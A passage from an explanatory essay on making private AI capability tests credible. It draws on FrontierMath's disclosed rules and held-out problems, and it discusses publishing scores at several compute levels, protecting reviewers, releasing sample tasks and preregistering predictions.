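FrontierMath shows that much of this is practical for a private test. Epoch publishes its standard prompt, the tools a model may use, its limit of a million tokens per problem and its rule of one point for each correct answer. It keeps a public list of changes and discloses that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it. Because Epoch withholds some problems or solutions from OpenAI, readers can also check for an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per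 cent of those that Epoch held out. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results do not clearly show that access helped.

The elicitation figures would be more useful if A published its score at several levels of effort. Suppose its model solves 35 tasks with a small computing budget, 44 with ten times as much and 52 with a hundred times as much. The score is rising by about eight tasks with each tenfold increase, so one more increase might take it to 60. If the scores were 49, 52 and 52, B would have less reason to worry. Neither series would help an attacker much, although a competitor might learn something about how well A's model uses extra computing power.

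Publishing the reviewers' names could expose them to bribes or threats, because they know the tasks. For a biology test, E could give the names privately to A, B and C and publish only the reviewers' qualifications and any ties to the developers.

Releasing a sample helps because outsiders can find mistakes that the test's writers missed. One of FrontierMath's public problems had a wording error, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. But a random sample of ten from the 100 secret tasks could miss the faulty ones, and E can't publish all ten if some are dangerous. It could publish the harmless ones in full, have outside specialists examine the others, and then announce how many of the ten were sound. E should write new tasks to replace those it publishes.

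Making predictions takes almost no effort and directly addresses METR's complaint. Before the test, A could write down the range in which it expects the score to fall, a few tasks it thinks the model can't do, and the result that would change its mind. If the details were sensitive, it could publish a hash of the document. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes hold such plans in a restricted register and have independent experts review the methods before any data are collected. If A predicts a score below 45 and its model solves 58, A has kept to the rule, but B has learned that A doesn't know its own model well. B could then reasonably ask for another test before A trains a larger one.
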